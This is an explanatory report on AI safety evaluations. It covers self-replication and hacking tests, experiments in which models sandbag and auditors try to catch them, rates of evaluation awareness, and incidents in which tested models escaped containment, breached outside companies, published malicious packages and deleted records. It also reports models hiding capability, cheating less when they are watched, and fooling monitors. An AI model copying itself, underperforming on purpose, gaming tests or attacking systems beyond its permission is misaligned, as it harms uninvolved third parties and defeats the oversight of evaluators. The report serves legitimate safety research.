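| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

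The rise in Claude's scores is far too large to be chance, but it was measured on one easy exercise. A model that passes that exercise four times out of five might still fail against a machine with ordinary protection. OpenAI's models improved unevenly, scoring zero twice before reaching 33%.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different weakness on each of the three targets. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with one set of instructions. The model broke into the second machine and installed itself there, that copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help before the researchers stopped it. Min (2026) quoted them in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate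 onto new machines* as saying that self-replication by AI "is no longer hypothetical".

One successful chain shows that self-replication from machine to machine is possible, but not how often it would work. In the repeated trials on a server, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of its attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If those rates held for a chain, about one attempt in 1,000 would get through all three, though a copy that could keep trying would succeed much more often.

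### Copying onto household devices

Zhou and Freeman were interested in cheap equipment, such as internet-connected ovens and television boxes. A model that needs a data centre is fairly easy to switch off, but one spread across people's homes has no central switch. They ran three main experiments.

In one test, a model with 26 billion parameters was divided among 15 television boxes, bought for about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so a 300-token reply would take about 13 minutes. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model running on nine kinds of hardware and succeeded on eight.

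The third experiment came closest to self-replication. The researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices, put them behind a firewall, and planted an AI program on one with instructions to spread. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed the copying. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open model in the test completed the whole process.

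The task was much easier than it would be outside the test because the eight machines accepted connections without a login. It was also easier because GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, as the imitation devices were too small to hold it.

### Copies of something else

Pan and colleagues count a model as having replicated only if the copy can do what the original does and would keep running if the original stopped. They tested open models for this reason. A closed model such as GPT-5.4 runs on its developer's servers, and outsiders don't have its weights. A "copy" that sends its questions to those servers would stop working as soon as the developer cut it off.

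Air and colleagues had the same difficulty with Claude and GPT, so they had these models install the larger Qwen model instead of themselves. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore measures how much better Claude became at breaking into a vulnerable machine and installing another developer's model. That Qwen model succeeded at the same task only 19% of the time, so the second generation of an outbreak started by Claude would be much less capable than the first. Only the runs in which Qwen models copied their own weights demonstrate self-replication.

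In Anthropic's eight-device test, GLM-5.2 was spreading a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a server, and switching off that server would have stopped it. The television boxes show that a fairly capable model can run on household devices, but the researchers had divided up the model and installed it themselves. Nobody has shown one model both spreading across such devices and running only on them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman acknowledging this: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

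### Acting on instructions

In all three end-to-end tests, the model was told to spread, so the tests measured capability. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* makes the same point about Palisade's result.

How much the test instructions matter depends on the threat. Air and colleagues discuss two: people who deliberately release a self-copying AI program, and a model that decides to copy itself. The instructions are realistic for the first threat, because a criminal would also instruct the model. For the second, they leave a large part of the question untested, namely whether the model would decide to copy itself without being told to.

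There is a little evidence that models sometimes try to copy themselves without being asked. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a model working on an unrelated task copied itself after learning that people planned to shut it down. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when their task put them under pressure and they had access to the necessary machines. Researchers designed both experiments so that copying was possible and useful, and the results don't measure how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

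AISI suggested in 2025 that the main barrier to replication might be models' limited ability rather than their unwillingness. The refusals in Palisade's tests are some evidence against this. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and the larger Qwen model in 77 of 124, even though the request came directly from the person in charge. But a criminal with an open model can retrain it until it stops refusing, so refusals offer less protection against deliberate release.

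### Which way the simplifications push

| Test | What made it safe or feasible | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Separate tasks, each with a fresh start; imitations of outside services | Can overstate the whole, because errors build up; can understate it, because copies can retry or skip a step |
| Pan and colleagues | Login details supplied; original and copy on one server; explicit instruction | Overstates the ability to spread |
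| Air and colleagues | One planted weakness and no defences; explicit instruction; closed models copied Qwen | Overstates the ability to spread, and for closed models does not show self-copying |
| Zhou and Freeman | No login needed; directing model on a separate server; explicit instruction | Overstates what household devices could support by themselves |

Zhou and Freeman call their eight-device result an upper bound on success in the real world, because real devices are harder to get into. Earlier sections described test results as lower bounds, because better elicitation might have found more. Both descriptions are right. Write $s(e,d)$ for the success rate with elicitation $e$ against defences $d$, and let $d=0$ stand for no defences. A test with elicitation $e_0$ measures $s(e_0,0)$. Adding defences lowers the rate and improving the elicitation raises it, so

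$$s(e_0,d) \le s(e_0,0) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_e s(e,d) \ge s(e_0,d).$$

The success rate that matters is the highest anyone could achieve against real defences, which could be above or below the rate measured in the test. The measured rate is an upper bound only for the same model with the same help, so someone with better tools or a later model could exceed it.

### The critics and the argument from the trend

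Security specialists have mostly objected to how weak the targets were. Jamieson O'Reilly compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly", as Landymore reports in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues themselves describe their targets as easy and undefended.

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out a more practical obstacle, which is that models are large and moving them creates a lot of network traffic. Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes in a common format. Uploading it from a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take six hours, and on a company network somebody might notice the transfer. This is a good reason to expect slow spread, but not a decisive one, because in some of Palisade's runs the agent downloaded the public weights directly from Hugging Face to the new machine, without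 anyone suggesting it. The small models that worry Zhou and Freeman are also quicker to move.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, criticized the Anthropic study more broadly. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. Nolan reports his points that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that Kurtzer saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in the results, and that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections.

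Kurtzer is right about the set-up and, on a strict definition, right that GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself. He is less convincing about the conclusion. Anthropic's headline was that models "may be capable" of self-replication, and Zhou and Freeman had already published most of the limits he listed. Enough cheap devices lack a login that a test without one is not absurd, though the researchers accept that this makes the result look more impressive.

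The researchers' main defence is that small and open models are catching up. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may follow soon after. They call the estimate rough. Air and colleagues expect open models to keep catching up with closed ones. Their results give this some support, since Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, did as well as GPT-5.4. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that the world is "rapidly approaching the point" at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

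The trend is a good answer to anyone who dismisses these tests because today's models fail at some step, but it doesn't answer O'Reilly's objection, because models could improve quickly against undefended machines and slowly against defended ones. To measure progress against defended machines, researchers would have to repeat the same test over several generations of models with the defences turned on. Supporting Ladish's claim would require that evidence, as well as evidence that copies can survive once people start looking for them. Palisade's public simulator of a worst-case outbreak can't provide either, because its results depend on assumptions about how well copies spread and survive.

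A 2025 study cited by Live Science argued that the ability to copy itself does not make an AI agent dangerous, and that its independence, goals and access to tools matter far more. Zhou and Freeman's own estimate also suggests a limit on the harm copies could do. According to 华尔街见闻, they calculated that two million hijacked devices could run about 133,000 copies of a model at once, but with only as much computing power as some 40 high-end data-centre chips. Such a network would be a serious nuisance and very hard to remove, but poorly suited to tasks that require a great deal of reasoning.

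### Containment and realism

Researchers could answer many of these criticisms by making the tests more realistic, but each improvement weakens the containment or creates something dangerous. Using real payment companies and identity checks would make RepliBench more convincing, but it would also mean attempting fraud against businesses that had not agreed to it. Testing on real television boxes, with the security they are sold with, would show whether Anthropic's result depended on a missing login. If the model succeeded, the researchers would have a working program for taking over devices in people's homes.

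Palisade's run across three continents was less isolated. The machines belonged to the experiment, but they had public addresses, and the model attacked one from another over the public internet. The instructions named only one target at each step. This limit was probably adequate for a model of this ability with humans watching, but would be a weak precaution for a model that might ignore its instructions.

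The trade-off between isolation and realism gets worse as models improve. A model that can break into a defended network and keep copies running there has many of the skills it would need to escape a test network, and later incidents made this risk more than theoretical. Researchers can isolate the test network more strictly, but that makes the test even less realistic.

Another limit is that the tests were short. Pan and colleagues stopped each trial after two hours at most, and Palisade's chain lasted less than three. An outbreak that doubled in size every few days would depend on what happened over weeks, as owners restarted machines, companies closed accounts and security firms shared their findings.

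AISI listed end-to-end tests with realistic security as future work, and described its ControlArena project, which simulates the inside of an AI laboratory, as a step towards them. A closed network with working monitoring and a team of human defenders could run for weeks without involving bystanders. Researchers could use it to test whether copies survive when people are trying to remove them, which none of the published success rates measure. They would still have to estimate how many real networks are as well defended as the one they built.

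## Hidden capabilities: experiments on models that underperform

If a model copies itself in a test, researchers can point to the copy, but they can't tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks an ability or is successfully hiding it. *Propensities Please* (2026), which tests for several kinds of misbehaviour that a model might conceal, describes sandbagging as harder to detect than the others. To detect it, testers have to compare the model's performance with its real ability, which they may not know.

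Researchers have worked around the problem in two ways. Some deliberately give models a hidden ability and see whether auditors can find it. Others measure evaluation awareness in ordinary models.

### Three causes of a low score

Suppose a model could answer 80 of 100 questions about laboratory work but gets only 30 right in a test. If the cause is weak elicitation, the model tried all 100 but lacked good instructions or tools. If it is trained refusal, the model declined 50 of them. If it is sandbagging, the model gave wrong answers to 50 questions it could have answered correctly.

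Refusal is usually the easiest to spot because the model tends to say that it is declining, but weak elicitation and sandbagging can produce identical transcripts. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that researchers build into a model for study from sandbagging that arises from what a model has learned to pursue. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the first kind.

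Some cases would not fit neatly under these headings. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, describes how a developer could cause hidden underperformance by mistake. An attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, or training a model to stop refusing may lead it to give poor answers to requests it used to decline. The test then understates what the model can do, even though nobody intends to mislead anyone.

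### What 100 failures show

Imagine that testers ask a model to carry out a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

If the true success rate were above 3%, 100 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%.

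The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Suppose instead that it deliberately fails in a share $w$ of its test runs and behaves normally in the rest. Its success rate in the test is then $(1-w)p$, and the 100 failures show only that

$$p < \frac{0.03}{1-w}.$$

If the model holds back in half of its runs, the upper limit on its true success rate rises from 3% to 6%. If it holds back in nine runs out of ten, the limit is 30%. If it holds back in more than 97% of runs, the limit passes 100%, and the test can't rule out any success rate.

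More runs help only if the model doesn't always hold back. If $w$ is 90%, 10,000 failures would bring the limit down to 0.3%, but if $w$ is 100%, testers would learn nothing from a million failures. Testers can't estimate $w$ from their results, because deliberate and genuine failures look the same in the records. The runs may also not be independent, since a model that recognises one version of a test will probably recognise the others.

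### Building a model with a known secret

To find out how well auditors detect hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose abilities they already know. The usual method is to train a model to do badly on certain tests unless its instructions contain a password. The researchers use the password to confirm that the model can still do well, then give the model to auditors who don't have the password. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

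Several of the ideas date from 2024. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how, in the same year, Tice and colleagues recovered hidden ability by adding random noise to a model, and Meinke and colleagues found that some models underperformed strategically as part of wider scheming. The scheming took place in scenarios that researchers had designed for the purpose.

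*Below-Chance Blindness* then tried a method that psychologists use to catch people who exaggerate an impairment. Someone who guesses on four-option questions will be right about a quarter of the time. To score much lower, the person has to recognise the right answers and avoid them. On 100 such questions, a guesser would get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,000 attempts.

The method failed on small models. When the researchers told them to underperform, the models favoured particular positions in the list of options, whatever those options were, instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* treats this pattern as a possible warning sign, but says a more sophisticated model might not show it.

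### An audit of five models

Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors many more methods and a harder problem. A "red team" of three or four researchers prepared five models, two sandbaggers and three benign. A sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. A benign model could score no more than five points below the model it came from. A "blue team" of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests included science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

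To provoke false alarms, the red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. An auditor who flags every strange model will catch many sandbaggers, but the company that hired the auditor will learn little about which models are sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple statistical tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The team got no feedback on its performance between the phases. The table gives the team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

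| Model | What it really was | Estimate after phase 1 | Estimate after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It also wrongly flagged all three benign models in the first phase and two of the three in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the sandbagger it had missed. Cedar answered its tests much as a weaker model would have, and people reading its answers took it for one, as Mahran's mathematical argument predicts.

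Even the correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was partly luck. The team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning puzzles (92%), where Oak was not sandbagging, and less suspicious of its results on the hacking exercises (75%), where it was sandbagging.

At error rates like these, a flagged model would be less likely to be a sandbagger than a model picked at random. Suppose that one model in ten sandbags, and that auditors catch half of the sandbaggers and flag two-thirds of the benign models, as in the second phase. Out of 100 models, they would flag five sandbaggers and 60 benign ones. About 8% of the flagged models would then be sandbaggers, compared with 10% of all the models.

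The real rates of detection and false alarms could be very different. Catching one model out of two is compatible with almost any detection rate, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer statistical guarantees from a single blue team and so few models. The red team also designed its benign models to look suspicious, so ordinary models should cause fewer false alarms. In an easier practice game, the auditors' methods mostly worked, though they missed one of two sandbagging models.

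The probes flagged Cedar on many of the tests, which reading its transcripts had failed to do. But they also flagged the harmless habits, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Training the models worked better than inspecting them. When the researchers trained each sandbagger on one correct example from a test, it recovered its full performance on that test. This is how the blue team caught Cedar. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking example. The researchers later found that doing so would probably have exposed Oak.

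Some of the benign models improved too, because they had room to do better. An auditor who sees a score jump therefore can't tell whether the model was hiding something or just needed an example. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train on examples from each test to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't diagnose it. This is sensible for a company deciding which safeguards to add, since the higher score is the one that matters for its threshold. It is less useful to anyone who wants to know whether a model is working against its developer.

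The examples may also have to come from the right test. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17% on the hacking exercises and by 41% on noughts and crosses. But Oak held back on only one kind of task, and training it on other kinds did not raise its hacking score.

Training the models to stop refusing did not help, although earlier studies had found it effective. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests got worse. OpenAI's practice of testing a version of each model that almost never refuses may therefore do nothing about sandbagging, even though it deals with refusal.

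Testers don't always have a correct example to use. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody may be able to write one for open-ended work such as research. For a dangerous task, the example could itself be dangerous. To draw out a hidden ability to help with biological weapons, testers might have to write the kind of answer they hope the model can't give, then train the model to give it. AISI avoided this problem by using ordinary benchmarks, so its exercise shows that the method works, but not that developers could safely use it on dangerous tasks, where they most need it.

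The noise method from 2024 also gave discouraging results. After the game, the researchers added noise to the two sandbagging models at various strengths and recorded the best result. Scores rose by about 9% on average on tasks where the models were sandbagging, and by about 4% on tasks where they were performing well. Scores had typically doubled in models that researchers had merely instructed to underperform.

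Two later studies approach the problem differently. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, from November 2026, reports that attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on, are organised differently in honest and sandbagging conditions. The difference recurs across several model designs, and would be useful to auditors if it also appeared when models sandbagged without researchers inducing it.

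*Propensities Please* gives a model the same kind of data-analysis questions under two conditions. In one, a note warns that the model will lose some of its abilities if it scores high. The researchers have already instructed the model to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests, so they expect it to score lower when the note is present. The gap between the two scores can reveal sandbagging even if nobody knows the model's true ability. A model that held back under both conditions would show no gap.

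### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness became a practical problem for developers in the autumn of 2025. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise tests and concluded that the company urgently needed more realistic ones. It still considered the model safe. Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's deception rates were low partly because it knew it was being tested.

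That October, Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for a crime. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the model had shown many clear signs of recognising all three scenarios. Because the tests were variants of those three, the company expected the model also recognised them when it did not say so. This is the failure of independence described earlier, in which many runs of a familiar test may provide only as much evidence as one run.

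Developers now publish figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one set from OpenAI and one from Apollo Research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives Anthropic's figure for a model it assessed in April 2026. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November.

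| Model and test | What counted as awareness | Rate | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's main behavioural tests | The model privately considered that it might be in a test | 29% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks from inside OpenAI | Signs in its written reasoning | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | Signs in its written reasoning | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.5: 27.7%, compared with the 41.1% |
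| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs of awareness that affected a choice | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

The rows use different definitions, so the 29% and the 43% do not show a rise. Within each row that has a comparison, the newer model recognises tests more often. Results also depend heavily on the test, as the two rows for Astra show. Astra gave signs of awareness about four times as often in Apollo's specially written scenarios as when continuing real coding tasks from OpenAI's records.

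A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. In a June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use. This awareness may be strongest in the tests where it matters most. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Mythos Preview's suspicion that it was being tested rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy.

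Awareness is hard to measure for some of the same reasons as other abilities. The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows models transcripts of tests and of real use and checks whether they can tell which is which. A question that drew out this ability well in one model could leave another guessing almost at random, so a low awareness score is another lower bound on what a model can do. Results also depended on which model had produced the examples of real use, enough to change how the tested models ranked.

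### Whether recognition changes the result

The $w$ in the earlier formula is the share of runs in which a model deliberately fails. It could be far smaller than the share in which the model recognises a test, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. Anthropic wrote of Sonnet 5 that awareness of being tested had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". cheema complains that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that information, outsiders can treat the 43% as a sign of a possible problem, but they can't judge how far to discount the other results.

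A small independent experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. The sentence cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. For the newer model, a test labelled as a benchmark would have missed about four-fifths of the cheating. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured how often models cheat, not what they are capable of, and a model that cheats less when told it is being tested does not necessarily hide its capabilities.

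In the replayed coding tasks, Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor. To check whether awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had shown awareness in its reasoning, and the figure was about 57%. Awareness shown in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but awareness that didn't appear there still could.

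The formula can also be used to calculate how much holding back would explain a good result. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while its predecessor had done so in 36 of 100. If Astra had behaved well on purpose in half of its runs, its true rate would still be only 0.34%. To disguise a true rate of 36%, it would have had to behave well on purpose in more than 99.5% of runs. Apollo, however, did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence either way, given the high awareness and the short time it had for testing.

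*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers strengthened their belief that they were being tested. Programming tasks were less affected. Models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly, but then produced correct code. The paper suggests that tests with checkable outputs may therefore be more reliable. That may not hold for models that have learned to underperform through training, since Oak underperformed on exercises that required writing code.

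There is a little evidence of models sandbagging without being instructed to. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that the testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced this behaviour, so it was only partly spontaneous. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging.

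How reassuring that is depends on the monitoring, and OpenAI's experience with Astra is a reason for caution. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This was a test of capability, and without such instructions Astra generally respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor. But OpenAI acknowledges that it can't tell from a model's actions alone whether poor work was deliberate. It relies on the model's written reasoning for that, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

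### Whether built cases resemble natural ones

Much of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or told to fail, and a model that began sandbagging on its own might look quite different. It might have to reason during the test about whether to underperform and on which questions, and an auditor could read that reasoning. Cedar and Oak didn't need this reasoning because the red team had trained them directly to sandbag. They may not even have represented their behavior as underperformance. Taylor and colleagues place them somewhere between a model that needs better prompting and one that is coherently scheming.

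A natural sandbagger that had a reason to hide an ability might also resist efforts to draw it out, whereas Cedar and Oak stopped underperforming after one example.

Taylor and colleagues accept all of this as a limitation, but they have a reasonable defence. Researchers can check an auditor's verdict only if they know whether the model is underperforming on purpose, and they know this because they built it. Training models directly to underperform also prepares auditors for future systems that may be able to do so without first reasoning in writing, though Taylor and colleagues concede that this is probably too pessimistic about today's models. The experiment also closely resembles one real threat, in which a developer trains a model to deceive its evaluators.

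The experiments give the objection some support. Noise roughly doubled the scores of models instructed to underperform, but it barely helped with models trained to do so. If two artificial kinds of sandbagging respond so differently to noise, sandbagging that arises naturally could easily respond differently from both.

This weakens AISI's encouraging result more than its discouraging one. A single model that fools experienced auditors shows that auditors can be fooled, however the model came to sandbag. The claim that one example reliably removes sandbagging is broader, because the method would also have to work on models that sandbag for other reasons. Both models in the exercise came from the same original, a version of Meta's Llama.

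### Overcoming it or assuming the worst

OpenAI lists two responses to sandbagging: better elicitation and a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. The most promising public elicitation method is AISI's single-example training. A developer using it would still have trouble knowing when to stop, because no score can show that the training has recovered all of the hidden capability, even when a rise shows that it has recovered some.

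In some of its dangerous-capability tests, OpenAI already counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound on the model's score. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 35 wrong and refuses 25. If it had tried to answer every question, it would have scored between 40% and 65%. The method works because OpenAI can tell a refusal from a mistake. But if the model might be sandbagging, any of the 35 wrong answers could be deliberate, so the only safe upper bound from the same test is 100%.

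A less extreme bound would have to come from other evidence, such as the scores of similar models or the model's own scores on related tasks where it has no reason to underperform. Either would give only an estimate, because a new model may be better than similar ones, and a model that underperforms as widely as Cedar did would also score too low on the related tasks.

The consequences of assuming the worst about a model depend on the threshold. Treating a model as High in biology means adding security and safeguards before its release, which a company can do without proof that they are necessary. Treating it as Critical means halting development, and few companies would do that over an ability that no test had shown. Google's level for stealth, which a model reaches when the ability can't be ruled out, is easier to apply because it leads mainly to reviews and monitoring.

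OpenAI does not say how much evidence of sandbagging it would need before using either response. If it waited for auditors to identify a sandbagging model, it would be relying on the step that went worst in AISI's exercise. After the first phase, a developer following the blue team's advice would have assumed the worst about three harmless models and released Cedar based on its test scores.

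## Incidents: tests that reached outside systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of whether they could carry out a cyberattack without human help. AISI, the UK government institute, reported a similar case from its own testing. The models attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

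OpenAI's case came to light first. In July, AI agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat on the benchmark. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

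### Four incidents at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

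All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm, in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't tell them which systems they were allowed to attack. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were in fact online. Anthropic had also left off the misuse filters used on its released models, as testers usually do in capability tests.

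| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Cut off its own target by accident, then broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name; in the most aggressive run, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
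| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, the public library of Python programs, and used a login leaked by one of the machines that installed it to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, went looking for it online and broke into an unrelated system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

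The damage was limited, partly through luck. Fifteen outside systems installed the software from Mythos 5, but Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. PyPI removed the software within an hour.

The affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the incidents, and Anthropic had initially missed them too. The incident with Opus 4.6 happened in January, so it went undetected for about seven months.

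### How Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) The models had behaved as if the real internet were part of the exercise, which Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable given what it had told them. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped on its own.

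Anthropic took back much of this in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now called the behaviour misaligned and faulted it for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness in pursuing a task. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

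The original run, in which the research model backed off, seems to have been a lucky one. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs, though it might have stopped later in others.

Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that a model had tried to hide its actions, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. Its tests before release had not predicted behaviour this serious. It found no single cause, but it regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of them partly on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released the other because staff found it more usable and tests at the time showed only a small difference in alignment between the two.

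### The trouble with telling a model it is in a simulation

Telling a model that its surroundings are simulated should be harmless if it is true. It may even improve the test, since a model that thinks its target is real might refuse to attack. But if the containment fails, the statement becomes false just when the model's own restraint is the only protection left. The chance of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{containment fails}) \times P(\text{model attacks} \mid \text{containment fails}).$$

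Suppose containment fails in one run in 100, and a model that knows it is on the real internet attacks one time in 100. Harm then occurs in one run in 10,000. If the model has been led to expect a simulation and attacks half the time, harm occurs in one run in 200, or 50 times as often.

Mythos 5 encountered plenty of evidence that it was online. Anthropic showed each piece separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 itself clearly recognised such evidence only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It once wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet", but concluded in its next step that it was probably still in a simulation.

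It is less clear that the false belief caused the attack. Anthropic re-ran the test from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model admitted they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about as often. Only telling it outright that it had reached the live internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Mythos 5 may have used the simulation story more as an excuse than as a reason. The research model responded more to changes in what it was told. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real, and never did when the sentence said the internet was simulated.

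The other two models did not rely on the idea that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In re-runs, evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against it. A notice denying permission cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. In these two cases, the larger mistake was probably failing to tell the models what they were allowed to attack.

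The simulation story also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In this case, seeing the reasoning made the monitor much worse, although developers often treat written reasoning as the best evidence of what a model is trying to do.

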